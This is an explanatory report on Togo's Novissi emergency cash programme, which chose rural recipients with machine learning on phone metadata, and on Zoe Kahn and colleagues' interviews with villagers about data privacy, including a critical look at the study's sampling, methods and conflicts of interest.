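# Zoe Kahn's interviews in rural Togo on cash aid targeted with phone data and machine learning

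## How Novissi chose recipients, and why Kahn studied it

The government of Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, launched the emergency cash programme Novissi on 8 April 2020, a month after the country's first recorded case of COVID-19. The name means "solidarity" in Ewe, one of Togo's main languages. People applied by mobile phone, a computer system checked whether they qualified, and the money arrived on the same phone number. In its first months the programme paid informal workers, mostly in and around the capital, Lomé. From November 2020 it also paid poor people in the countryside, relying there on machine-learning software that estimated how poor each phone subscriber was from records of their phone use.

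Between 2021 and 2023, Zoe Kahn, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues interviewed 124 people in rural Togo about the programme and about such uses of phone data. Thirty-two answered questions specifically about data privacy, and the findings in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024) are based on their answers.

### A voter card and a basic phone

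Governments usually target aid to the poor using a register of households and what they live on, but Togo had no such register in April 2020. Its last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth, and the pandemic ruled out a door-to-door survey. The state did have a voter list, updated in late 2019, with about 3.6 million names, or roughly 87% of adults. Voters had given their home area and occupation when they registered. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how the government used this list to screen applicants. People could receive money if they applied, were registered in an eligible area (at first Greater Lomé), and had given an informal occupation such as vendor, hairdresser or taxi driver.

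The fullest account of the procedure is *Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023), a joint case study by the government and the World Bank. Cina Lawson was the minister in charge of the programme. An applicant dialled a short number to open a USSD menu, a text menu that the phone network sends to even the most basic phone, without internet. The applicant agreed to the use of their data, then typed in a surname, a voter ID number and a second number printed only on the voter card. The second number was there to stop fraud, because voter rolls from the February 2020 election still hung at some polling stations, and anyone could otherwise have copied a neighbour's ID number and applied in their name.

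Each applicant needed their own SIM card, but several people could share a phone by taking turns putting their cards in it, as long as each card went with a different voter ID. Successful applicants received the money in a mobile money account, which is held with the phone operator and works on a basic phone. If they had no account, the operator opened one. Women received 12,250 CFA francs a month (about US$22.50) and men 10,500 (about US$20), in two equal payments. The government paid women more partly because they are poorer on average and more often excluded from financial services. In Devex's *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives*, Lawson recalled that the aim was for people to receive cash directly, "with no intermediaries".

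In the summer of 2020 the government tried a simpler rule in Soudou, a canton (an administrative unit above the village) with a local outbreak. Everyone registered to vote there could receive money, whatever their job, and about 5,800 people did. One of the three villages where Kahn did her main fieldwork is in Soudou. In the other two, eligibility depended on phone data.

### From satellite images to a list of phone numbers

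Occupation was a poor way to choose recipients in the countryside, where so many people farm, and the budget was too small to pay everyone in a canton. The American charity GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, agreed to fund a rural phase. The government wanted the money to go to the poorest people in the poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, and a group of academics worked out how to identify them.

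The researchers began with a map that divides the country into squares of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres. Software had estimated the living standard in each square from features it had learned to associate with wealth, such as roofing materials and road surfaces in satellite images, and the number of cell towers. The researchers averaged the squares in each canton, weighted by population, and ranked the cantons from poorest to richest. Aiken and colleagues say the software was trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries, while Lawson and colleagues say it was trained on Togo's own household survey of 2018 and 2019. Either way, the map showed only an average for each place, not differences between villagers.

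Published descriptions also differ on whether 100 or 200 cantons qualified, because the program expanded. The rural phase opened in the 100 poorest cantons on 2 November 2020, and Aiken and colleagues studied that stage. The government added the next 100 on 12 April 2021. Kahn and colleagues, who did their village fieldwork later, give the final figure of 200.

To pick out individuals, the researchers trained a model on people whose living standards they had estimated from a survey. In September 2020 they phoned people whose phone records suggested they lived in the 100 cantons. Each interview took about 40 minutes, and 8,915 were usable. Respondents described their households and possessions, and agreed to let the researchers link their answers to their phone records. Measuring a household's consumption takes far longer than 40 minutes, so the researchers estimated it with a formula drawn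 from the 2018–2019 household survey, which predicts daily consumption from twelve facts such as assets, education and the number of children. The model learned to predict these estimates from phone use.

Novissi chose recipients using mobile phone metadata, an operator's records of who contacted or paid whom, when, and through which tower. Togo's two operators supplied the data.

| Use of the phone | What the operator's record contains |
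|---|---|
| Calls | Numbers of caller and recipient, date and time, duration, cell tower |
| Text messages | Numbers of sender and recipient, date and time, cell tower |
| Mobile internet | Date and time, amount of data used |
| Mobile money | Numbers of payer and payee, date and time, amount, type of transaction, account balances |

The records don't include what people said or wrote. They show location only when someone uses the phone, and only roughly, as the position of a cell tower.

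From these logs the researchers calculated between 857 and 1,042 figures for each subscriber, depending on the period, such as how many different people the subscriber called or how large their typical mobile money balance was. They then used gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The method searches for the combinations of figures that best match the survey-based estimates of poverty, so the researchers did not write rules themselves, such as one that heavy callers are rich. Much of the predictive power came from geography, measured by the number and share of a person's calls in each of Togo's 40 prefectures, the districts above the canton. Calls at night, mobile internet and mobile money also helped predict poverty.

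The researchers ran the finished model on all 5.83 million subscribers active on the two networks between March and September 2020. Because the rural phase had money for only about 29% of registrants, they set the eligibility cutoff at a predicted consumption of US$1.25 a day. Roughly 750,000 phone numbers across the country fell below it. The government received only those numbers, without the call records or consumption estimates, and loaded them into the Novissi system.

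After that, applying worked much as it had in Lomé. Some people on the list received a text inviting them to register. When someone applied, the system checked their voter card, whether they were registered to vote in an eligible canton, and whether their phone number was on the list. If all three checks passed, it immediately paid the first of five instalments, each worth 8,170 francs for women and 7,000 for men.

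In an invented example, Ama and Yao are registered to vote in the same eligible canton. Ama makes a few short calls a month, all through one tower. Occasionally a relative sends her a little mobile money, which she withdraws the same day. Yao calls people in Lomé and Ghana, his calls pass through towers in three prefectures, he buys mobile data every week, and he usually has 40,000 francs in his account. In the survey, people who used their phones as Yao does tended to be better off. The model estimates US$2.10 a day for Yao and US$1.05 for Ama. Both dial the number and have valid voter cards, and neither has answered any questions about income. Only Ama's phone number is on the list, so only she receives money.

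The sources disagree about what Yao would have heard next. Kahn and colleagues write that people who did not qualify received a text message telling them they were not eligible "at this time", and they cite the government's case study for this. But the case study contains two versions. In its overview, every applicant learns by text whether they are eligible. In its step-by-step chart of the rural phase, applicants receive a confirmation that they have registered, and those who do not qualify then hear nothing, because the programme kept them on file in case the eligible areas or criteria changed. If they rang the hotline, an operator explained that they might still be considered later. The chart is more specific than the overview and matches the detailed text on the rural phase, so people who did not qualify probably usually heard nothing. This would have affected many people, since Lawson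 and colleagues count about 520,000 registrations in the rural phase and 138,531 people paid.

The 138,531 people who qualified through phone data were only about one in seven Novissi recipients. The earlier scheme, which based eligibility on occupation, paid about 820,000 people.

### The 2020 grant

Applicants consented to the use of their data when they registered, and survey respondents consented when they took the call. But the scoring came before registration and covered every active subscriber in the country, including millions who never applied. To protect privacy, the researchers replaced phone numbers with codes before the analysis, kept the records on secure university servers and signed agreements with both operators. Aiken and colleagues concede that it is often still possible to re-identify some people in such data.

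They also estimated that the model missed 53% of the poorest people it was meant to find. But this didn't show whether Togolese villagers minded this use of their phone records, or what might worry them about it. Kahn and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had asked people who might be affected by the use of phone metadata such questions, and its participants were university professionals in Wales. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* lists adaptations of the method in Malawi, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so the question now extends beyond Togo.

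The research began while the rural phase was still being developed. In autumn 2020 the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American non-profit that funds social research, awarded a rapid-response grant to Kahn and Joshua Blumenstock, a Berkeley professor who works on machine learning and poverty. The grant was for US$7,000, according to Kahn's CV. Its abstract discloses that Blumenstock had supported the Togolese government by developing the algorithms that the project would study. The project's questions were how the algorithms might affect people's safety and privacy, and whom they might leave out.

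The plan in the grant was to develop a tool called "Social Impact Scenarios". The researchers would ask affected communities what concerned them, then turn those concerns into stories for engineers and policymakers, early enough to influence the design. In the published study, the interviewers instead read villagers four short scenarios based on experts' arguments for and against using phone data, and asked what they thought. That is a reasonable way to find out whether villagers share the experts' fears, but it doesn't start from the villagers' own concerns, as the researchers had planned. The main fieldwork also began in February 2023, well over a year after the rural payments had ended.

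### The team and its publications

The interview paper has five authors, two of whom had worked on the targeting model. Emily Aiken was first author of the 2022 evaluation, and Blumenstock was a co-author. Blumenstock was also Kahn's co-adviser, a member of her thesis committee and the principal investigator on the 2020 grant. Kahn's other two co-authors are Meyebinesso Farida Carelle Pere, an independent researcher in Togo who advised on local norms and checked translations, and Nitin Kohli, a privacy researcher at Berkeley's Center for Effective Global Action. In December 2024, after the fieldwork, Kahn received a further US$20,000 from the centre in partnership with GiveDirectly, which had paid for the rural transfers.

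None of this is hidden, and it helped the team, which understood the programme from the inside and could recruit its first interviewees from earlier phone surveys. Still, the main published accounts of the rural selection come from people who built or ran it, and the interview study is not fully independent of them. Its finding that villagers were mostly relaxed about the government seeing their phone data is convenient for the method's designers. The finding may well be right, but it would be good for a team with no stake in the method to ask the same questions.

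*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* was accepted in autumn 2024 for CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, and came out in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*, volume 9, issue 2. Kahn also wrote a manuscript alone on the role of human intermediaries in digital aid in rural Togo, although Lawson had hoped to have none. In 2025 her website still listed it as submitted. Her CV lists no Togo paper at FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, although she served on its programme committee in 2024. The CV gives her thesis topic as data privacy and social cohesion in digital social protection in rural Togo. She has since completed her doctorate, and in January 2026 RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, announced that she was joining it as a postdoctoral researcher.

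## How the interviews were done and what they can show

The 124 interviews took place in three rounds. The first two were pilots, and in both of them the questions about privacy largely failed. Kahn and colleagues report these failures, which explain the form of the final interviews.

### Two pilots

Between January and May 2021, while Novissi was still paying people in the countryside, the team phoned 16 people in villages across Togo. It chose them from people who had answered earlier phone surveys, 28,174 of whom (out of 28,902) had said that researchers could contact them again. The team picked men and women of different ages, regions and languages, including some whom Novissi had paid and some whom it had not.

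The calls lasted between 25 minutes and three hours. Interviewers first asked about Novissi, then about phone records. They asked people how they would feel if someone could see where they made calls, how many they made, or how much was in their mobile money account. They also asked whether it would matter if that someone was the government, a researcher in Togo or the United States, an NGO or a company.

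Many people talked at length about Novissi but struggled with the questions about data, mostly because they didn't know what an operator records. Some misunderstood how precisely the records show location. Others assumed that the operator kept the content of their calls and texts, so they were answering a different question from the one asked. The group was also fairly well schooled. Ten of the 16 interviews were in French, and seven people had attended high school.

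To address this, the team made laminated picture cards for four kinds of data: mobile money, calls, text messages and location. Pere, the Togolese co-author, helped make the pictures familiar. They showed the map commonly used in Togolese schools, and basic phones rather than smartphones. During interviews, people explained what they meant by picking up, rearranging and pointing at the cards.

In December 2022 the team tested the cards with 20 people in two villages, one in the north and one in the south. The cards worked, but when interviewers then asked how people would and would not like such data to be used, many said they couldn't imagine any use, good or bad. Kahn and colleagues concluded that they had been asking villagers to do the job of privacy specialists. For the main fieldwork, they decided to start with what people keep from one another in daily life, and to read aloud short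 stories describing uses of data.

After the pilots, the researchers also began the main fieldwork with an idea of what they would find. Their notes from 2021 already recorded little worry about surveillance by distant, powerful bodies, and after December 2022 they suspected that people were more concerned about spouses and neighbours. Finding the same pattern repeatedly gives it some support, but interviewers who expect an answer can unintentionally steer towards it in their follow-up questions.

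### Three villages

The main fieldwork lasted seven weeks, from February to April 2023. The team interviewed 88 people in three villages, 57 men and 31 women. It interviewed 32 of them about data privacy and the other 56 about Novissi and digital social protection, meaning aid that people apply for and receive by phone. The researchers also went to funerals and markets, helped farm yams and peanuts, and spent afternoons talking under mango trees.

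The privacy paper uses the 56 Novissi interviews only as background. Kahn also has an unpublished manuscript on human intermediaries in rural Togo, and her CV lists a talk on the subject at Oxford in October 2024, but it has no information on which interviews that work draws on. This makes the Novissi interviews, the larger part of the main fieldwork, harder to assess than the rest.

The team chose the villages to differ in region, language, ethnicity, the way Novissi had selected people, and how many had registered.

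| | Village 1 (north) | Village 2 (Soudou) | Village 3 (south) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey | 40 minutes from the city of Kara, paved road | 1 hour from Kara, partly dirt road | 1 hour from Tsévié, near Lomé, dirt road |
| Interview languages | Kabyé | Kabyé, Kotokoli | Ewe |
| Who could receive Novissi | Poorest, judged by phone data | Nearly all adults | Poorest, judged by phone data |
| Canton's eligible voters who registered | 37.32% | Not reported | 0.83% |
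| People interviewed | 27 | 36 | 25 |
| Paid by Novissi | 13 | 26 | 5 |
| Registered but not paid | 13 | 8 | 15 |
| Did not register | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Kahn and colleagues date the single payment in Soudou to July 2020. Debenedetti (2021), in *Togo’s Novissi Cash Transfer*, a case study for the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, dates the scheme there to August. She notes that civil servants could not apply, and counts 5,680 recipients, or 85% of the canton's adults. So no algorithm had chosen who got paid in Soudou, where 36 of the 88 people interviewed lived. Kahn and colleagues report that views on privacy were no different there.

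Registration was about 45 times higher in the first canton than in the third, and the paper doesn't explain why. We can't learn much about this gap from the interviews in village 3, because 20 of the 25 people interviewed there had registered, in a canton where fewer than one eligible voter in a hundred had. Registrants were overrepresented because recruitment deliberately sought people with different experiences of Novissi. But someone who registers when almost nobody else does may be unusual in other ways, perhaps more at ease with phones or more willing to trust the government.

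The same doubt applies to the 32 people in the privacy interviews. Novissi had paid 15 of them, another 13 had registered but not been paid, and four had never registered. So 28 of the 32 had already chosen to give their details to a government programme by phone. If some villagers stayed away from Novissi because they distrusted the state with their data, this sample was unlikely to include them.

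Nineteen of the 32 participants were farmers and five sold goods at markets. Nine had no schooling, seven had been to primary school and 16 to middle school. None had reached high school. The ten of all 88 participants who had were in the group that talked about Novissi. Participants did not need to own a phone, and some had none.

### Questions, cards and stories

The privacy interviews had up to three parts. All 32 people took part in an open conversation about what they would not want others to know, why, and who those others were. Fifteen then used the picture cards to discuss how sensitive each kind of phone data was. Thirteen of those 15 also heard the four stories.

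Each story began "I want you to imagine for a moment that the government of Togo", followed by something the government was worried about:

- **Aid for the poor.** The government is concerned about poor people and decides to give money to the poorest.
- **Forced labour for the poor.** The government is concerned about the economy and decides to force the poorest people to work.
- **Calls timed around worship.** The government wants to phone people about new programmes without interrupting religious services.
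- **Punishment of the non-religious.** The government is concerned that people are becoming less religious and decides to punish those who don't practise.

In both stories about poverty, the government uses phone data to look for the poorest people, and treats having a lot of mobile money or often travelling to Lomé as possible signs of wealth. In both stories about religion, people who don't make or answer calls during Muslim prayer times or church services might be religious. Within each pair, the data and the guesses drawn from it stay the same and only the purpose changes. Interviewers read the stories in random order, and after each one asked how the person felt about the government using phone data in this way, and why. They didn't say how likely the story was or ask the person how likely it seemed. Pere had advised that oral storytelling is still common in Togolese villages, and the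 team found that people responded well to the format.

The stories neatly separate objections to the data from objections to the purpose, but they make the purpose too obvious. Hardly anyone will defend forced labour, so people's verdicts are not very informative, and their reasons matter more. The stories also assume that the method works, with money likely to go to the poor and not to the wealthy, so they did not prompt the doubts that most listeners raised about its accuracy.

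None of the four stories covers one of the specialists' main fears, "function creep", in which a government gathers data for a good purpose and later uses it for a bad one. The government in each story has a single purpose throughout, so a villager could approve of the aid story and reject the forced-labour story without considering that the first might lead to the second.

Novissi and digital cash aid generally did not come up in the privacy interviews, though two interviews started with Novissi and moved on to privacy, and several people raised the programme themselves. What people said in these interviews is therefore mostly not a judgement on Novissi. Still, participants had reason to think of the programme. The team had introduced its research to the villages as a study to inform future cash programmes using mobile phones, many participants at first took the team to be part of Novissi,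 and the aid story describes something very like it.

### Consent, translation and analysis

In each village, a local development committee that handles administrative work helped to find participants. A request that comes through a local official can be hard to refuse, so the team told people that taking part would not affect anyone's aid. Consent was spoken because not everyone could read. Participants chose where to talk, often in public, since Pere had warned that a private meeting might look secretive. The team also offered off-the-record conversations, so that neighbours would see people taking part but the researchers would leave their answers out of the study. Nobody accepted this offer, perhaps because nobody felt pressured to take part, or because admitting it was awkward even then.

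The public setting also matters for the results, because people were talking about secrets and the government, often within sight of others and in interviews arranged through a local official. The team did not ask about political views, reasoning that support for the government in Togo tends to follow ethnicity and region, so a varied sample should include both supporters and critics. That is plausible, but 46 of the 88 people were Kabyé, the ethnic group of the ruling Gnassingbé family. With so few people in each group, the finding that ethnicity and region made no difference to most answers is weak evidence.

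Togolese interpreters worked on all the interviews. The researchers spent two to five hours going through the questions with each interpreter, and asked them to convey the meaning rather than translate word for word. The interpreters had to take particular care to say that the operator "records" data, because saying that it "knows" the data might make people picture an employee reading about them. Pere, who speaks French and Ewe, spot-checked the English transcripts of interviews in those languages. Local speakers did the same for Kabyé and Kotokoli, the languages of 63 of the 88 main interviews.

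The researchers analysed the transcripts inductively, drawing themes from them instead of starting with a list. They labelled passages, grouped the labels that recurred and wrote memos as they went. Pere guided the interpretation. Kahn and colleagues don't say whether more than one person labelled the same transcripts, a common check on how far themes depend on who does the labelling.

They then sent a draft to the three village committees, had it translated into French when the committees asked, and discussed it with each committee in several phone calls. One village leader remarked that European schooling has influenced African perspectives too, and the researchers used this in the paper to question the usual contrast between Western and non-Western values. Researchers rarely go back to the villages in studies of this kind. But the committees had helped to recruit the participants, and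 the paper gives most speakers' ages, though it changes their names. A committee member might be able to guess who had said what, an uncomfortable risk in a study of what people hide from their neighbours.

### What a sample of 32 can establish

Long conversations are a good way to learn about concerns that a survey writer would not think to list, and the reasons behind them. A small sample can work well for this. If one villager in ten has a certain worry and will mention it when asked, the chance that at least one person in a random sample of 32 brings it up is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. With 13 people, the chance falls to about 75%.

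Estimating how common a worry is would require interviewing many more people. Even if 13 randomly chosen villagers all gave the same answer, about a fifth of the population could still disagree. These 13 were also not a random sample. Local committees helped select them from three villages chosen to be different, and all had time for a long interview. A count such as "ten of 13" therefore describes only the people interviewed and should not be turned into a percentage of rural Togo.

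Kahn and colleagues justify interviewing fewer people in the later parts by citing saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. The opening conversation needed more people because it was broad and the answers varied, while fewer were enough for the questions about the stories, which were narrow and drew similar answers. They add that many participants had stopped work to talk, and sometimes there was only time for one or two parts.

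The argument is reasonable but limited. *Finding a path in a methodological jungle*, a study of how people adapt to illness, cites research suggesting that 12 interviews can be enough to find the main themes and 16 to understand what people mean by them. By that standard, 15 and 13 people are enough for the themes but slightly too few for the meanings. These thresholds are rough, though. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* notes that researchers define saturation in several ways, and that some put more weight on whether a sample is adequate than on its size. *Saturation in qualitative research* adds that the explanations behind the themes, as well as the themes themselves, must have stopped yielding anything new.

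Kahn and colleagues don't show when new themes stopped appearing, whereas the illness study shows that fewer than 5% of its codes were new after 13 interviews. Some participants missed the stories because the team had heard enough and others because they had to get back to work, but it is hard to tell how many were in each group. People may have given similar answers to the story about forced labour only because it left little room for different ones.

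Kahn and her co-authors also warn that people who didn't mention a theme in an interview may not disagree with it. So a worry that nine of 32 people raised unprompted may well trouble some of the other 23. The warning also applies to the paper's best-known finding, that villagers rarely spoke of surveillance or the power of the state. But the interviewers did ask directly how people would feel if the government had their data, so that finding doesn't rest only on what people left unsaid. The researchers wrote the stories partly to learn whether villagers disagreed with the specialists or had just talked about other things. However, only 13 people heard the stories, and none of the stories was about being watched.

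## What villagers said about privacy and trust

In the opening conversations about what they would not want others to know, villagers mentioned money most often. They also named affairs, infertility, theft, witchcraft and sex, all of which could show that someone was breaking local norms. Kahn and colleagues counted the reasons people gave for keeping their finances private, and did the same when the conversation turned to phone records.

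| What people raised | Sensitive information in general (32 people) | Phone records (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 14 | 4 |
| Jealousy | 9 | 6 |
| Loss of control over money | 6 | 11 |
| More worry about people nearby than about distant bodies such as the government | 7 | 11 |

The researchers call these harms relational, because they follow when a spouse, relative or neighbour learns something. Interviewers did not suggest shame, jealousy or control to anyone, but they did ask how people would feel if their spouse, household, village, the government or researchers had their phone data, as Kahn and Kohli (2024) explain in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*. The contrast between people close to them and distant institutions therefore came partly from the questions, while the reasons were people's own. Naming the spouse may also be why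 so many more people raised control over money once they were looking at the picture cards.

### Spouses and neighbours

Abide, a 38-year-old woman, once had nothing to feed her family for three days. She told only her brother-in-law, because her relatives might have told her to leave her husband. Senyo, a 33-year-old man, had a work-for-pay arrangement because he could not afford a motorcycle. He thought he might have to leave the area if the village found out.

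Villagers had reasons to hide good fortune as well as hardship. Mawuena, 35, said that if he planned to build a house, he wouldn't tell his in-laws until it was finished. They might mention it to someone who had nothing to eat that day, and envy would ruin the plan before it started. Sadjida feared that a jealous person might use witchcraft against her just because she was managing to eat at home.

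Control over money was mostly a matter between spouses. Meyebinebè, a 42-year-old woman, said that if she made a profit of 1,500 francs and told her husband, he would ask to borrow 1,000 and never pay it back. The other 500 would go on food, leaving nothing for her business. She also expected him to go drinking and beat her.

Men also worried about their wives knowing their finances. Tchilabalo, 36, described a neighbour who had been saving to repay a microfinance loan. After he beat his wife during an argument, she took the money and left in the night. Tchilabalo concluded that wives should not know their husbands' finances, though the story could just as well be about a woman escaping violence. Several people said that couples share such information when a marriage is good and hide it when it is bad, so a balance that is harmless for a spouse to know may become dangerous if the marriage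 worsens.

### Why mobile money worried people more than calls

Soumbalo, a 38-year-old man, did not want his wife to see his mobile money transactions because they would reveal an affair. He was less worried about his call records. He said a wife who sees a payment knows there is something between the two people, but she can't tell from a list of calls what they talked about. He thought a transfer could also harm both people if the village found out about it. The sender would look rich and attract envy, and the recipient would look dependent and feel ashamed.

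Mobile money records show a person's finances directly, whereas someone looking at calls or locations has to infer them. A few participants thought this inference was possible. Tchilalo, a 28-year-old woman, thought her calls and travel could show that her business was doing well, and Senyo said much the same about his travel. But participants generally did not mind others seeing where they had been or whom they had called unless they could imagine a way to misuse that information.

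That condition matters because software can find patterns that no spouse would notice. Soumbalo is right that one call reveals little, but the Novissi model got much of its predictive power from where people made their calls. The villagers' calm about location is good evidence of what they expect from a neighbour who has their records, but weaker evidence of what they expect from a government that can analyse those records by computer.

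Four of the 15 people were glad to learn that operators keep these records, because the records could settle an argument over whether someone had sent money. This complicates any attempt to hide the records, since an entry that someone uses to prove a payment to a doubting relative could also reveal that payment to a spouse.

### Why the government seemed safe

Soumbalo did not mind the government seeing the transfers he hid from his wife and neighbours, because "they can't envy me". Tchilalo said the government was far away and did not know her personally. An official in Lomé won't gossip in the village market, ask for a loan or steal savings.

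People also hoped the government would help them if it knew about their hardship. Abide said she would not be ashamed if the government knew she had gone three days without food, and that it might support her. Holali, a 30-year-old woman, had borrowed money from her father-in-law and did not want the village to know, but she would "feel nothing" if the government knew, since she thought its job was to assist people. Tchilalo liked the idea that officials could see who was poorest and put those people first.

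"Trust" is too strong a word for some of what villagers said. Someone can believe that the government has no reason to shame or rob her without believing that it keeps its promises. Kahn and colleagues cite research on digital IDs in Namibia and India, where people's views of privacy depended on their relationships with organisations, including the state. The Togolese participants seldom described such a relationship, and the interviewers did not ask about one.

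The numbers are also less clear than the summary. Kahn and colleagues write that people "generally" had no concern about the government having their financial information, but only seven of the 32 drew the contrast in the opening conversation. The paper doesn't report how many people answered a question about the government or how many objected. The discussion of phone records provides better evidence, since 11 of 15 people drew the contrast there. In Kenya, *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated Mobile Money Services* (2024) similarly found that almost all users were uneasy about local agents seeing their data, while only a few worried about the mobile money companies.

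One villager, 60-year-old Djidula, did fear surveillance, and raised it himself after the interviewer explained what operators record about mobile money. He compared the phone to a father whose child must obey. He said anyone who wants mobile money has to use one of the two operators and has "no other way out". He also said that "he who has a phone has nowhere to hide", whereas in the old days a man could hide money and nobody would find it until he died.

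Djidula's fear raises a real issue of consent as well as surveillance, because people who depend on a service can't refuse the records that come with it. Novissi, for example, paid people only by phone. Djidula didn't need technical training to arrive at this fear, but his interview doesn't show how many other villagers share it.

### Four imagined uses of phone data

All 13 people who heard the four stories wanted the government to use phone data to give money to the poor and to avoid phoning people during worship. They all rejected using it to force the poor to work or to punish people who don't practise a religion. Naka, a 30-year-old woman, called the forced-labour plan "a kind of slavery that's coming back in Togo". Their approval of the helpful uses depended on the government guessing correctly, which ten of them doubted it would do. Nobody raised any other concerns when interviewers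 asked.

The story about phone calls and worship is the most informative of the four. In it, the government guesses from phone records who is religious, which many privacy specialists would find troubling in itself. The villagers accepted this in return for a small convenience and objected only when it led to punishment. They were judging how the government used the information, and the guess itself did not seem to bother them.

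### What the specialists fear

Kahn and colleagues call the villagers "experiential experts", people who know a situation from living in it, and the specialists in privacy, law, computing and development "domain experts". In the specialists' writing on phone data they found four common concerns:

- Someone could re-identify people in records without names.
- Analysts often use the records without asking phone users for consent.
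- Many poorer countries have no specific law on such uses.
- Governments could use the records for surveillance.

Linnet Taylor (2016), in *No place to hide*, examines these dangers using a case from Côte d'Ivoire. In 2012 and 2013 the phone company Orange gave 150 research teams anonymised records drawn from about five million subscribers, in the name of development. Taylor's main worry is function creep. Few people would object to using phone records to help earthquake victims, but the same methods can help plan transport, then predict migration, then stop migrants before they reach a border. Each step is small, so it is hard to say where the use became unacceptable.

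Removing names does not solve this problem, because a hostile government can follow or attack a group without identifying its members. Taylor also describes how re-identification might work in a village. Neighbours can often tell who uses the phone most. If that person sells their call history, an attacker can match it with the anonymous records and begin to identify everyone they called. This attack depends on what neighbours know about each other, which connects the specialists' fear to the villagers' fear.

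Taylor drew on 60 interviews with academic researchers and data scientists, not with the people whose phones produced the data. Her argument explains why villagers might not worry about distant observers, since people seldom know that anyone is analysing their records. Their lack of worry is therefore not evidence against her. But her argument does little to address Meyebinebè's problem, which is that her husband wants her 1,000 francs.

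Kahn and colleagues conclude that each group sees dangers the other misses. They compare this with location-tracking apps in the United States, where specialists warned about companies and the state while women warned about violent partners. They also suggest that Western societies see privacy as individual and other societies see it as collective, although elsewhere in the paper they question such contrasts. Given the American example, living with the person who might misuse the data probably explains the difference in concerns better than culture does.

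### Other explanations for the trust in government

The most serious alternative explanation is that participants hoped for aid. Many at first thought the team belonged to Novissi, and anyone who believes that visitors can influence payments has a reason to describe their poverty and little reason to object to data collection. Kahn and colleagues accept that this may be why people talked so much about money and saw the government as a source of help. They don't believe it changes their overall conclusions, but they don't explain why.

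Abide told the researchers about three days without food, which she had otherwise mentioned only to her brother-in-law. They take this as a sign that people find it easier to confide in outsiders, but she may have been describing her hardship to people who she thought could send money.

Hope of aid doesn't explain everything villagers said. Soumbalo said the government couldn't envy him, which has nothing to do with receiving help. The story about worship included no offer of money, although the phone calls in it were about government programmes and a listener might have imagined another scheme like Novissi.

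People may also have been careful about criticising the government, particularly as many spoke in public. The offer of off-the-record conversations and the interpreters' watch for signs of discomfort help people who don't want to take part more than those who take part but watch what they say. But people interviewed by phone in 2021, with no visiting team for the neighbours to see, had also expressed little worry about surveillance. Participants were also willing to condemn the government in the stories about forced labour and punishment, although it is safer to condemn an imaginary plan than to admit distrust of actual officials.

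The stories stated the government's purpose outright. Kahn and colleagues accept that how likely a story seemed might affect how strongly people felt, but not whether they approved. That is less clear for aid than for forced labour, because approval could depend on whether people expect the government to use the phone records only for aid. The interviewers did not ask whether villagers believe the purposes a government announces, which would be more useful to know because no government announces that it will misuse phone records.

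None of these explanations accounts well for the fears about spouses and neighbours. People had little to gain from officials by saying that a husband takes his wife's profits or that a neighbour might turn to witchcraft, so the evidence for those fears is stronger than the evidence for trust in the state.

### Two design problems

Kahn and colleagues give two examples of what goes wrong when designers listen to only one group. The first concerns data trusts and cooperatives, which some specialists propose as a way to move control of phone records from companies and governments to the people who produce them. A designer who followed this advice might give a village's records to a village elder. That would reduce the state's power, but it would also give a neighbour everyone's mobile money history, which is what the villagers feared. A designer who listened only to the villagers might leave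 the data with governments and companies, much as it is now, which would keep the risk of surveillance.

The researchers suggest storing data locally under strict rules about who in the community can see it and why. They would also add sunset clauses, which set end dates for collecting, keeping, analysing and sharing the data. These measures are sensible but incomplete, because somebody local still has to run the system, and that person has relatives and neighbours. Sunset clauses protect people from the government only if someone can make the government obey them.

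The other example is aid like Novissi. Specialists might recommend asking for consent or using mathematical protections such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. Neither would stop a husband from seeing a payment message on a shared phone. A consent request sent by text could even reveal to whoever holds the phone that its owner has applied. Mathematical protections are also limited here because the programme must eventually pay particular phone numbers.

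Designers who considered only the villagers' worries might hide recipients' status on the screen, teach people to use phones without help and choose wording that reduces the stigma of aid. The government could still keep the records and use them for something else. Kahn and colleagues would combine discreet screens, pictures for people who can't read, and limits on who may use the underlying data, for what purpose and for how long. Discreet screens look the easiest of these to adopt, since a programme can change its own messages without a new law or institution. The researchers report no trial of either design and call their proposals a first step.

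### Reception

Few scholars have responded to the paper, which came out only in 2025, and there seems to be no published rebuttal or attempt to repeat the study. Related work is appearing, such as *No, I Can't Be a Security Personnel on Your Phone* (Zou, Munyendo and Tweneboah, 2025), which reports on 41 interviews in rural Ghana about the risks of relying on other people to charge a phone or find a signal. Two of the Togo study's own authors have made the clearest use of its findings.

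Most of the attention from policymakers and industry came before publication, and through people Kahn already knew. On 29 July 2024 she spoke on an online panel about public participation in algorithm design, co-hosted by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The US General Services Administration's notes on the panel, *Open Government in Action* (2024), mention the need for both "experiential experts" and domain experts, and for simple, culturally relevant visuals. Both points match Kahn's work, though the notes don't attribute them to a speaker.

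An official from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, described a similar experience at the same event. Her department had simplified a model for identifying children at risk of abuse, but this did little to build trust. Families cared more about how the service would treat them and whether it would meet needs such as meals and diapers.

Deirdre Mulligan, then the principal deputy US chief technology officer, closed the event. In *Remarks of Principal Deputy U.S. CTO Deirdre K. Mulligan* (2024), she named Kahn among the speakers who had shown that public participation can reduce the harm algorithms do. Mulligan was also on Kahn's thesis committee, and she had co-written a framework that Kahn drew on for the Togo interview questions. That same month, according to Kahn's CV, Kahn presented the findings and their implications for generative AI to Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board while she was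 a summer intern there. There is no public sign that either talk changed a policy or a product.

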